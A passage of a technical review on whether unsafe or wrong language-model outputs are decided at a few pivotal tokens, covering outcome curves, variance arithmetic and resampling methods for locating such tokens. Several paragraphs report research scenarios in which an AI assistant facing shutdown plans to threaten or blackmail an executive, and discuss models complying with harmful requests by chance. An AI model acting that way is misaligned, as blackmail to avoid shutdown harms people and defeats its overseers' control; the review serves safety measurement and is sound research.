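# Are Unsafe Language Model Outputs Decided at a Few Pivotal Tokens?

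## What it means for a token to decide an output

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a random draw usually picks the next one, so a model can refuse a dangerous request on one run and comply with the same request on the next. AI safety researchers want to know where in the text such runs diverge, and researchers who study wrong answers in mathematics have the same question about failed solutions. One proposal is that the outcome depends on a few pivotal tokens, where the chance of a bad outcome changes greatly.

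Variation between runs is fairly common. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) ran 876 harmful prompts twenty times each on four open models of modest size, using five random seeds at each of four levels of randomness. Another language model marked each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one kind of mark, while the rest got the same mark all twenty times. The instability varied widely by topic. About 89% of the requests for copyrighted material had fewer than sixteen of the twenty marks in agreement, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the fifteen about self-harm.

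### How a model writes

A token averages about four characters of English, so 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 words, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example that starts with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all". Random sampling takes "all" 44% of the time, "the" 33%, and so on. Either way, the chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. The model never goes back to delete a token, so it can only correct one in the text that follows.

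Temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing the network's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 and at 0.1 to 0.95, while at 10 the four words are nearly equal, between 0.23 and 0.27. Setting the temperature to 0 is the usual way to request greedy decoding. Another common setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens from the draw. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a top-p of 0.5 keeps only the two most likely.

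Greedy decoding should give the same text every time, and in practice it mostly does. Google Cloud warns of slight variation at temperature 0, and Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts still received different marks under different seeds at that setting. Larsen attributes this to rounding in the graphics processors and to inconsistent marking. Experimenters also can't always choose the settings. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature and top-p, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, so outside testers have to accept the provider's sampling. Any probability of an unsafe answer applies only to a model under particular sampling settings.

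### The outcome curve

A trace is a complete generated text, including any visible reasoning. Cutting a trace after its tenth token, for example, leaves a prefix made up of the prompt and those ten tokens. The model can then write a new continuation, called a rollout, from that prefix. A judge labels each rollout. For harmful requests, the judge is usually another language model. For mathematics problems, it is a comparison with the known answer, and for code it can be a set of tests.

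The outcome probability at a prefix is the probability that a continuation sampled from the model ends in a given outcome, such as an unsafe answer. There are too many possible continuations to list, so experimenters estimate this probability from a sample. For example, *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran 64 rollouts from each position in a solution and took the fraction that reached the right answer. Methods that use less compute test fewer positions. The outcome curve plots the outcome probability at each token along one trace.

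The curve starts at p₀, the outcome probability given the prompt alone, which is the rate at which the model gives unsafe answers to that prompt. It ends at 0 or 1, because a finished text leaves nothing to sample and the judge has given it one label. This assumes that the judge always labels the same text the same way and that the curve runs to the end of the text. Larsen compared two judges on the same responses and found that they agreed on 89.1%, so curves drawn with different judges may differ. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stop their curves at the end of the reasoning, before the model writes its answer, so they need a category for traces where the right answer is still the most likely at that point but the model then writes a wrong one.

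Their version tracks the probability of every possible answer, which they argue is better than tracking entropy, a common measure of how uncertain the model's answer is. The same argument applies when the possible outcomes are safe and unsafe. A 0.1 probability of an unsafe output gives the same entropy as a 0.9 probability, so a trace could go from probably safe to probably unsafe and have the same entropy before and after.

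*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) plots such a curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o on a competition mathematics problem, using 529 rollouts after each token. The probability of a correct answer began at 0.31. It jumped when the model wrote "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of the most likely token, "product". It later fell when the model wrote "(a)", which had a probability of 0.12. The report calls these tokens pivotal, and its illustration uses a change of 0.2 in the probability of a correct answer as the cut-off. Other papers use the terms "forking tokens" or, for drops only, "cliff tokens", and set the cut-off differently.

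### Four answers

There are four views of what decides an output. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that individual tokens anywhere in a trace can send the text towards very different outcomes. A narrower view puts the decisive tokens at the opening of the response, where the model starts either to refuse or to comply. On a third view, the prompt has already settled the outcome, so the curve starts close to 0 or 1 and sampling hardly affects the result. The fourth view is that influence builds up over many small steps and no single token stands out.

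A result in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) supports the prompt view. A simple linear readout of the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before any response exists, predicted almost perfectly whether the greedy response would be a refusal. Its AUROC was at least 0.992 on all seven models, where 1 would mean that the readout ranked every refused prompt above every answered one. But this accuracy doesn't show how often sampled responses depart from the greedy one. When one of the models sampled at the very high temperature of 2, on prompts it refuses under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens.

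### The arithmetic of the curve

Three elementary facts follow from the definition of the curve, whatever the model or the topic.

**The outcome probability before a token is an average.** Let p be the outcome probability at some prefix. The next token could be any of several, with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, and after each of them the outcome probability takes a new value, p₁, p₂ and so on. Every continuation begins with exactly one of these tokens. By probability, a share q₁ of the continuations begins with the first token, and a share p₁ of that group ends in an unsafe answer. The other groups work the same way, and adding them up gives

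p = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …

Bigelow and colleagues compute the distribution of outcomes before a token by sampling continuations after each plausible next token and weighting them by that token's probability. As a result, the curve has no predictable drift. If the model were likely to turn unsafe three sentences later, the rollouts from the current token would already include those endings, and the curve would already be higher.

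The identity holds only for on-policy text, meaning text that the model samples from that prompt under the same settings as the rollouts. Forced text, which an experimenter inserts, can move the curve anywhere. Greedy traces are also off-policy because they take the most likely token every time, so the steps in their curves need not average to zero. Bigelow and colleagues use greedy traces as their starting texts and then sample the continuations.

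**A token of probability q can move the curve by at most 1 − q.** Suppose the token leads to outcome probability a, and the alternatives lead on average to b. The averaging identity says p = qa + (1 − q)b. Subtract this from a and the result is

a − p = (1 − q)(a − b).

Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the bound follows. A token with probability 0.99 can move the curve by at most 0.01. In this sense, a near-certain token cannot be pivotal, even if it looks important in the text.

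The bound works in only one direction. An improbable token can move the curve a long way, but usually does not. The GPT-4o solution contained many tokens with probabilities of 0.1 or less that barely moved the curve, since choosing a different word for the same thing does not affect the answer. The most likely token can also be pivotal if its probability is well below 1.

Ko and colleagues report that between 9% and 48% of their cliff tokens, depending on the model, are "deterministic", meaning that the model gave the token a probability above 0.99. Their test counts a drop as a cliff only if it is at least 0.18, and the bound rules out a true drop that large at such a token. Something in the measurement must therefore explain these cases, and the most likely cause is chance error in estimates from 64 rollouts.

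The bound is looser for a long run of near-certain tokens, because the same derivation applies to a whole string, with q as the string's probability. A hundred tokens at 0.99 each have a joint probability of about 0.37, so together they could in principle move the curve by as much as 0.63. The bound therefore rules out a single near-certain token being pivotal, but it is compatible with the view that many small steps decide the output.

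**The initial variance equals the sum of the expected squared changes.** A natural measure of the uncertainty left at a prefix is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. It is 0.25 when p is one half, and it vanishes when p reaches 0 or 1. Write d for the change that the next token makes. The square of the new value is then

(p + d)² = p² + 2pd + d².

Over the possible next tokens, d averages to zero by the averaging identity, so the middle term drops out. The expected square therefore grows, at each token, by exactly the expected value of d². At the end of the text the curve stands at 0 or 1, and each of these numbers is its own square, so the expected final square is the same as the expected final value, which is p₀. The growth from start to finish is p₀ − p₀², and hence

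p₀(1 − p₀) = the expected sum of the squared changes over all tokens.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses this result to test whether people change their minds too much. Its example is a person who watches two fair coin tosses and cares whether both come up heads. The probability of two heads starts at 25%. If the first coin shows heads it rises to 50%, and if the second then shows tails it falls to 0%, for a total squared movement of 5/16. The other three sequences give 5/16, 1/16 and 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 1/4 times 3/4, as the result implies. The first toss contributes a third of this average and the second two thirds, although the coins are identical. How much a draw settles therefore depends on when it happens and what is still undecided.

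Augenblick and Rabin note that the measure has to use squared distances rather than plain ones, because it must count one large jump as more than a series of small steps in the same direction. A jump of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the total, while ninety steps of 0.01 together add 0.009.

Given the prompt, the outcome has variance p₀(1 − p₀), and the token draws together account for all of it. A few tokens decide the outcome if most of this variance comes from the draws at a few positions.

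### A worked example

Suppose a model responds unsafely to a harmful prompt with probability 0.10. Before the first token is sampled, the variance of the outcome (safe or unsafe) is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. The response can begin with "I", as in a refusal, or with "Sure".

| First token | Probability | Unsafe probability after it | Change | Probability × squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.9 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.00576 |
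| "Sure" | 0.1 | 0.82 | +0.72 | 0.05184 |

The averaging identity holds, since 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. The last column adds up to 0.0576, so this one draw resolves 64% of the total variance of 0.09. All later tokens together account for the remaining 0.0324.

Now take a different model with the same unsafe probability of 0.10 on the same prompt. Here every token is a fair toss between two words, one of which raises the unsafe probability by 0.01 while the other lowers it by 0.01, until the curve hits 0 or 1. One trace in ten still ends unsafe. Such a trace begins at 0.10 and ends at 1, exactly like an unsafe trace that opened with "Sure", but it gets there through 0.11, 0.12, 0.11 and so on, with a great deal of wandering. Each token resolves 0.0001, about a tenth of one per cent of the total. It takes 576 of these tokens to resolve what the choice between "I" and "Sure" resolved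 at a stroke. (The standard formula for a random walk of this kind gives an average length of 900 tokens, and 900 × 0.0001 is again 0.09.)

These two models both give unsafe outputs 10% of the time, so someone who sees only the final labels cannot tell them apart. A filter on the first word would catch most of the first model's failures but would be useless against the second's.

In real traces, the decisive token may come at position 12 in one trace and position 300 in another. Averaging the expected squared changes at each position over many traces would make these abrupt changes look gradual. It is safer to follow each trace separately and measure how much the draw at each token could be expected to move the curve. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015), a paper on how audiences enjoy mystery novels and sport, defines suspense as the variance of the next belief and surprise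 as the distance between the present belief and the last one. The first token in the table has the same suspense in every run, 0.0576, but its surprise is 0.72 if the response opens with "Sure" and only 0.08 if it opens with "I". A search for large jumps in refusals would therefore miss this token, even though a different draw there could have changed the outcome.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measure concentration in individual traces with the index (ΣJ)² / (K ΣJ²), where K is the number of steps in the trace and J is the size of each step. The index equals 1 when all steps are the same size and 1/K when only one step has a nonzero size. Across sixteen models and four sets of reasoning questions, it varied more between traces of one model on one set (a standard deviation of 0.25) than between models (0.21). So a model's traces need not all be concentrated in a few steps or all spread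 over many.

The same breakdown of variance applies to the prompt view when a test uses more than one prompt. Suppose a test with many prompts gives unsafe answers 10% of the time. If every prompt has an unsafe probability p₀ of 0.10, the draws produce all of the variance. If a tenth of the prompts always give unsafe answers and the rest never do, the prompts produce all of the variance and there are no pivotal tokens to find. In general, the overall variance is the variance of p₀ across prompts plus the average of p₀(1 − p₀). A test that samples each prompt once cannot separate the two parts.

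### Three claims that people run together

Saying that a token "decided" an output can mean that the token settled the outcome by chance. The model could have sampled several different tokens at that point, and the one it sampled moved the curve a lot. The squared changes measure this effect. Even in this sense, "settled" is often too strong, since 32.4% of the 358 traces in which Ko and colleagues found at least one cliff still reached the correct answer.

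A second claim is that replacing the token would change the outcome. This claim concerns an intervention, and the replacement may be a token the model would almost never have written. Suppose the unsafe probabilities after "I" and "Sure" stay at 0.02 and 0.82, but the probability of "I" rises from 0.9 to 0.999. Forcing "Sure" in place of "I" still raises the unsafe probability by 0.80. But the prompt now has an unsafe probability of about 0.021, "I" changes it by less than 0.001, and sampling the token resolves roughly 3% of the variance, down from 64%. With two possible tokens, the variance resolved is q(1 − q) times the squared gap between the unsafe probabilities that follow them, where q is the probability of the token more likely to lead to an unsafe output. Replacement experiments measure the gap but not q, which determines how often the model takes the unsafe branch without intervention.

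The converse does hold, in that a token that settled the outcome by chance is always one whose replacement would have mattered. By the formula behind the 1 − q bound, if a sampled token moved the curve by 0.72, the alternatives must lead, on average, to a value at least 0.72 away from the one the sampled token led to. How much a replacement would have mattered depends on which token replaces the original. Bigelow and colleagues observe that many tokens could cause a fork if someone swapped in a word like "coconut", so they consider only alternatives the model was reasonably likely to sample. One can also compare the chosen token with the best one available, much as a chess engine scores a mistake.

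The third claim is about where the error becomes visible to a reader. Sometimes this is also the pivotal token. In one trace from Ko and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B was factoring 1,092 and wrote a second 7 where a 3 belonged. The probability of a correct answer collapsed at that 7, and the final answer was 22 instead of 25. In another trace, the visible error and the pivotal tokens were in different places. Qwen3-4B was solving a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and the probability of success fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. The arithmetic error, the number 443, was at neither token. The model then wrote "But wait" and began to correct itself, and the probability recovered to 0.80.

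A pivotal token need not be an error. Abdin and colleagues describe a choice between cross-multiplying an equation and multiplying both sides by the denominators one at a time. Both are valid, but their model reached the right answer more reliably by cross-multiplying. Similarly, "Sure" can be pivotal in an unsafe response even though the word itself is harmless. A reader asked to mark where the response went wrong would probably point to the first dangerous instruction. But the model may already have been almost certain to write that instruction, in which case the curve hardly moves there.

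## How resampling locates pivotal tokens

A pivotal token can look harmless, so reading a trace is a poor way to find one. Researchers estimate the outcome curve instead, in the simplest case from N rollouts at every prefix. Ko and colleagues work out what this costs for a trace of T tokens. A rollout that starts after token t has about T − t tokens left to write, so N rollouts from that point take N(T − t) tokens. Over all positions this adds up to

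N × T(T − 1)/2 ≈ NT²/2.

Studying one response of 500 tokens to one prompt, with 64 rollouts per position, requires generating about 8 million tokens. Doubling the response length quadruples that total. The study's 1,610 traces, from seven models with at most 8 billion parameters, took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs. Traces averaged just over half an hour of GPU time on grade-school arithmetic and seven and a half hours on AIME problems.

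Lowering N uses fewer tokens but makes every point on the curve noisier, since the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.06 with 64 rollouts and 0.16 with 10. Most of the methods below try to use fewer tokens, and each can miss pivotal tokens in a different way.

### Searching by halves

Abdin and colleagues built Pivotal Token Search in 2024 to produce training data for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The search tests only a few positions. It starts with the whole response and compares the outcome probability before and after it. If the difference is below a set threshold, the search drops the segment. Otherwise it splits the segment in two and repeats the process on each half, down to single tokens. A single token counts as pivotal if it changes the outcome probability by at least the threshold.

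Suppose a correct solution has sixteen tokens and the search uses a gap of 0.2. The probability of success starts at 0.5, jumps to 0.9 at token 3, falls back to 0.5 at token 6, and rises to 0.95 at token 12. The search compares the starting value of 0.5 with the final value of 1 and cuts the text in half. The probability rises from 0.5 to 1 over tokens 9 to 16, and three more cuts narrow this rise down to token 12. But the probability starts and ends at 0.5 over tokens 1 to 8, so the search drops that half and misses tokens 3 and 6, which each changed the probability by 0.4. The search needs estimates at five positions instead of sixteen.

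Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the search is sure to find every pivotal token only if the curve is near-monotone, meaning that it moves in nearly the same direction throughout. The curve in their GPT-4o example is not near-monotone, because it jumps at "negative" and later falls at "(a)". They add that the search returns only pivotal tokens, which is true when the probabilities are exact but not when they are estimated from a sample. The search is fast because nine halvings are enough to isolate one token among 500.

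They ran the search only on questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. With a gap of 0.2, this filter also ensures that the search gets past its first comparison, since a finished text has a success probability of 0 or 1, and both are at least 0.2 away from the starting probability. For each pivotal token, they then used the text before it as a prompt and paired a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it. Training on these pairs changes the model's preference at that one position, while training on whole solutions would also reward or penalize the many improbable tokens that don't affect the answer.

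### Testing every token

Ko and colleagues pay the full price and run 64 rollouts from every position. What they add is a threshold that depends on how noisy the two estimates are. Write p for the estimated probability of success before a token and p′ for the estimate after it. The token is a cliff if

p − p′ > 0.1 + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/64 + p′(1 − p′)/64).

The square root is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided test at the 95% level, and the 0.1 means that a drop must be significantly larger than 0.1, rather than zero, to pass.

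| Before | After | Drop | Threshold | Cliff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.238 | Yes |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.242 | No |
| 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.182 | Yes |

The second and third rows have the same drop but different results, because estimates near 0 or 1 vary less than estimates near one half. A fixed cut-off of 0.2 would flag all three rows. The threshold at the point of detection is never below 0.18, so a trace whose chance of success never reaches 0.18 cannot contain a cliff.

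The number of cliffs depends heavily on the base value. Ko and colleagues found 709 cliffs at 0.1, 202 at 0.2, and 80 at 0.4. They kept 0.1 because the stricter values missed many drops that they considered clear triggers of failure. To save compute, they stopped drawing a curve once it had stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

They also checked whether testing every fourth token would be enough. This found only 41% of the cliffs that the full procedure had flagged, and testing every 32nd token found 35%. Sparse testing missed some drops because the curve recovered before the next test, and a binary search can miss tokens for the same reason. In other cases, several small drops between two tests added up to a large one, and about 40% of the segments that sparse testing flagged contained no cliff. These percentages measure agreement with the full procedure, which also makes errors.

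In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) apply a different rule to the same kind of data. They define a "critical token" as the first token in a wrong solution after which none of 64 rollouts succeeds and the success rate stays below 5% for the rest of the solution. Suppose the chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.10 at one token, then drifts down to zero over the next thirty. Ko and colleagues would mark the token with the large drop, while Lin and colleagues would mark the one where the chance reaches zero. The two groups can therefore pick different tokens in the same trace even if they agree on the success rate at every token.

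### Sampling the branches not taken

A curve along one trace shows only the effect of the tokens the model sampled, so if a response opened with "I", the curve doesn't show what would have followed "Sure". Forking Paths Analysis, which Bigelow and colleagues introduced in 2024, also samples continuations from such alternative tokens.

The model generates a base text by greedy decoding, and the experimenters record the probabilities of the leading candidate tokens at each position. They take up to ten candidates per position with a probability of at least 5%, append each one to the base text before that position, and sample 30 continuations. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation. The answers give an outcome distribution for each candidate, and averaging these distributions, weighted by the token probabilities, gives one for each position. Resampling used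 about a million tokens per base text, or $2 at GPT-3.5 prices, so the experimenters used only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

Bigelow and colleagues then use two statistical models to find turning points. The first, change point detection, divides a series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates where the breaks fall. It works on a single number per position, so they reduce each outcome distribution to its distance from the distribution at the start. They accept that a text has a change point if at least one break is more than nine times as probable as none. The model cannot detect changes that leave this distance the same. For example, if the probability of an unsafe answer starts at 0.5, the model misses a later fall from 0.8 to 0.2 because both values are equally far from 0.5.

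The second model is survival analysis, a technique from medical statistics, and it deals with the branches. At each position, the hazard h is the total probability of the candidates that would have led to a clearly different distribution of outcomes. "Clearly different" means a distance above 0.6, which for a safe-or-unsafe outcome is a gap of about 0.42 in the unsafe probability. The chance that sampling passes the first t positions without taking any such branch is

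S(t) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ).

(The paper's printed formula is one minus the product of the hazards, which would rise towards 1 as the text gets longer. The plotted values fall, so they appear to follow the standard form given here.) If twenty positions each have one such branch with a probability of 5%, the survival rate is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. A low survival rate can come from one very risky token or from twenty slightly risky ones, and only the individual hazards show which.

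### Pooling neighbouring positions

Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token. Unless that token is pivotal, their outcome probabilities are nearly equal, so rollouts from one prefix also help estimate the other's. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses this to reduce the number of rollouts needed.

The method has three stages. First, the PELT algorithm chooses the break points that best fit the outcome counts, with a penalty for each break. Second, the method pools counts from nearby positions, only from the same segment, and gives less weight to those further away. Finally, it tunes the penalty and the width of the pooling window by testing the fit on held-out data. With 20 rollouts per position, for example, it fits the curve to 16 and checks it against the other four, and does this five times. If ten positions in a flat stretch have 20 rollouts each and count equally,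 the pooled estimate uses 200 rollouts, and its standard error at p = 0.5 falls from 0.11 to 0.035.

The test used 100 multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters. One model was resampled at every token, and the other, a reasoning model, at every sentence. The reference curves used 200 rollouts per position, and the whole data set took 1.77 billion tokens. For the model resampled at every token, smoothing 30 rollouts per position was as accurate as using about 7.3 times as many rollouts without smoothing. That multiple was 22 with 5 rollouts per position and only 1.6 with 100.

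Smoothing improves accuracy mostly on the flat stretches of the curve. Around changes of 0.20 or more, the size that Abdin and colleagues call pivotal, the smoothed curve was slightly less accurate than the raw one. Wide spacing between tests did more harm there. With 30 rollouts per tested position, the error around forks rose from 0.067 when the tests were four tokens apart to 0.159 when they were sixteen apart. It levelled off at wider spacings, which indicates that the curve had missed the fork altogether. The method also builds in the assumption that a curve consists of smooth stretches and a few breaks. This is close to the hypothesis under test, so a smoothed curve with few breaks is weak evidence for it unless a raw curve from many more rollouts has the same shape. Bigelow and colleagues made that comparison, and the section on noise discusses the results.

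### Resampling whole sentences

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so computing a token-by-token curve takes more compute than most researchers have. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied traces that averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. At 100 rollouts per position, the formula NT²/2 gives about 885 million tokens for one such trace. Resampling only at the start of each sentence reduces this to about 30 million, but no longer shows which word in the sentence mattered.

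An older shortcut was to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to give a final answer. Bogdan and colleagues object that this underrates early steps. If the answer depends on a calculation that the model always performs near the end, every forced answer before that point is wrong, and the plan that led to the calculation seems to have had no effect. Full rollouts avoid this because the model goes on to do the calculation.

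Their own measure, counterfactual importance, compares two sets of 100 rollouts. One set starts just after the sentence, and the other starts just before it, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place. The new sentence often means the same as the old one, in which case the comparison is uninformative. Bogdan and colleagues therefore convert sentences into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and keep only rollouts where the similarity between new and old is below the median for the data set. If r(x) is the share of rollouts with outcome x when the original sentence is present, and p(x) is the share when a different one replaces it, the importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

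Σ p(x) log [p(x)/r(x)].

Suppose 60% of the rollouts are unsafe with the sentence and 20% without it. The sentence's importance is 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4), or 0.33. If instead 40% are unsafe with the sentence and 80% without it, the importance is also 0.33. The measure gives the size of an effect but not its direction, so a sentence that makes unsafe output less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely.

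Because of the filter, counterfactual importance compares a sentence only with replacements that express a different idea, while the outcome curve compares it with everything the model might have written there, including the same idea in other words. A sentence whose content was almost certain to appear can therefore score high and barely move the curve, as can happen when replacing a single token. Its score is also imprecise, because if 95 of the 100 replacements repeat the idea, the filter leaves only five rollouts for the estimate.

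A reasoning model may also drop an idea and return to it a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the one removed. If the match is close enough, they cut the text at that sentence and resample from there. They repeat this until no match appears or they reach a maximum number of rounds. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survived. A second measure, counterfactual++ importance, repeats the Kullback–Leibler comparison using only rollouts in which the idea never came back.

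Suppose a trace contains a plan to threaten an executive, and when the sentence with the plan is removed, the plan reappears two sentences later in every rollout. Ordinary counterfactual importance would be close to zero, because the rollouts end the same way with or without the original sentence. Counterfactual++ importance could be large, because it compares traces that contain the plan with traces that lack it entirely.

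Macar and colleagues also spread the rollouts over many traces. In a study of how a model screens résumés, they generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled only once from each sentence, and sorted the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by meaning. The average change in the decision across a cluster shows how sentences of that kind tend to affect it, but not what decided the outcome of any one trace.

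### Replaying the same random draws

All of these methods draw new random numbers for each rollout, so they estimate how often a text with a given token would end badly. Someone investigating a single incident may instead want to know whether that particular response would still have ended badly if one token had been different and all the later random draws had been the same.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, answer this by separating the model's probabilities from the randomness of the sampler. At each position, the sampler draws a random number U for every token in the vocabulary from a fixed bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest value of

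log(probability) + U.

This rule, known as Gumbel-Max, selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. The values of U do not depend on the text, so the experimenter can save the state of the random number generator, change one token, and regenerate the rest of the response with the same values.

If token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and their random draws are 0.5 and 0.3, adding each draw to the log of its token's probability gives totals of −0.01 and −0.62. The sampler picks the higher total, which is A. If a change earlier in the text raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the same draws give 0.14 and −0.90, so the sampler still picks A, whereas fresh draws would pick B 30% of the time. With the same draws, the sampler can switch from A to B only if the change raises B's probability relative to A's, a property Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual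 stability. For example, with A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, the totals are −0.42 and −0.21, and the sampler picks B.

They illustrate the difference with a story about a Captain Lyra, whom they renamed Maeve in the first sentence. With fresh random draws, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the saved draws, it matched the original for more than a sentence, then diverged and ended differently. The new name had changed the model's probabilities enough to alter the text even with the same random draws.

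For a given prefix, replaying a changed text gives the same rate of unsafe endings as ordinary rollouts when averaged over all possible sets of draws. But each replay gives only one ending, and that ending can differ between samplers that produce the same probabilities. Stability is also not guaranteed when the sampler uses top-p. The saved draws are tied to positions rather than words, so if the new token makes a sentence one word longer, every later draw applies to a different part of the text. Outsiders who test a hosted model usually have no access to the sampler's state.

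### Cheaper proxies

Some measures don't require rollouts. The simplest is token entropy, −Σ p log p over the candidates for the next token, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. It can be calculated as the model writes, without running the model again.

Entropy is useful for ruling out positions. Ko and colleagues set a cut-off at 0.056, the lowest entropy possible when the top token has a probability of 0.99. Depending on the model, 64% to 78% of all tokens were the most likely choice at a position with entropy below this cut-off. Because of the 1 − q bound, a search could skip these near-certain tokens and avoid most of its rollouts, as long as it tests again after a long run of them.

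Entropy is much worse at picking out pivotal positions. An even choice between "So" and "Thus" has an entropy of 0.69 but probably no effect on the outcome. In the earlier example, the choice between "I" at 0.9 and "Sure" at 0.1 has an entropy of only 0.33, yet it resolved 64% of the variance.

Lin and colleagues propose contrastive estimation. They sample 64 solutions to each problem and train one copy of the model on correct solutions and another on common wrong ones. Each token in a wrong solution then gets a score s, where

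log s = (1 + β) log P⁺ − β log P⁻ − log Z.

P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the first and second copies give the token, β is a weight set to 1, and Z is a normalising constant. A token with a low score is likely to be critical. Before normalising, a token scores 0.5 if both copies give it a probability of 0.5, but 0.02 if the first gives it 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5.

They estimate that the score takes 0.002% of the compute that rollouts take on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 grade-school problems, where rollouts use 581,425 tokens per wrong solution. This estimate leaves out the 64 solutions sampled for each problem to build the training data. The rollout figure implies solutions of about 135 tokens, so the samples add some 65 million tokens and bring the total closer to 1.5%, which is still far less than rollouts use. However, the score detects tokens typical of wrong solutions in general,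 which may not be the ones that changed the odds in a particular trace.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) makes a similar comparison for safety, between a model before and after its safety training. It feeds safe responses to harmful questions through both versions and records the probability each assigns to every token. It calls the 50 vocabulary items with the largest overall gaps "safety tokens". The list shows which words safety training made more or less likely, but it does not identify positions in a trace. A word can also become much more common after training without affecting whether the response is safe.

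### When the outcome is an unsafe answer

Researchers developed most of these procedures on questions with an answer key. When a language model judge replaces the key, they have to decide which responses count as unsafe. Macar and colleagues study a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, sorts the responses into six categories, including "veiled threats" and "explicit blackmail". Whether veiled threats count as blackmail would affect every point on the curve.

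If a judge's error rates are constant, they distort the curve predictably. Suppose the judge flags a share s of the unsafe responses and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones. A true probability p then appears as f + (s − f)p. This multiplies every change on the curve by s − f and shifts the whole curve up by f. When only 1% of responses are unsafe, a false alarm rate of 1% roughly doubles the apparent rate. Errors that depend on wording are worse because they can create false jumps. If a judge tends to flag anything that opens with "Sure", the curve will jump at "Sure" whether or not the rest of the response is harmful.

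Resampling also has difficulty when unsafe outputs are rare. At a base rate of 1%, 64 rollouts contain 0.64 unsafe endings on average, and 53% of the time they contain none. A token that raised the unsafe probability from 0.01 to 0.15 would make an unsafe ending fifteen times as likely, but Ko and colleagues' test, if adapted to detect increases, would miss it because the threshold would be an increase of 0.176. Forking Paths Analysis can miss rare tokens because it excludes those with a probability below 5%. If a model opens with "Sure" 1% of the time and always complies after that, that token accounts for its unsafe responses, but the analysis never samples it.

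More rollouts would make the estimates more precise but require more computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, counting a response as harmful if a judge scored it at least 0.75 out of 1. Depending on the model, this found at least one harmful response for 6 to 60 times as many requests as a single greedy response did. With 10,000 samples, the standard error on a rate of 1% is 0.1 percentage points. But those samples all start from the prompt, so they give only the first point of the curve. Getting the same precision at every token of a 500-token response would require generating 1.25 billion tokens.

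Drawing curves for randomly chosen responses would not help either. Suppose only 1% of responses end unsafe, and a share s reach an unsafe probability of at least 0.2 at some point. At least a fifth of the responses in that share end unsafe, so 0.2s can be at most 1%, and s at most 5%. If a token changes the probability by 0.2 in either direction, the probability must be at least 0.2 either before or after it, so at least 95% of responses contain no such token.

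Researchers therefore usually start from traces that ended in unsafe output. Macar and colleagues took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Finding such traces takes relatively little compute. At a base rate of 1%, finding one unsafe response of 500 tokens requires sampling about 50,000 tokens, while estimating its curve requires 8 million.

If a set contains only unsafe traces, every curve in it has to climb to 1 at some point, so the averaging identity no longer holds across the set, and a rise by itself is not evidence for pivotal tokens. The relevant evidence is whether the curve climbs in one step or many. Such a set also leaves out responses in which the model came close to complying but a token sampled by chance led it back to a refusal.

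## The case that a few tokens decide

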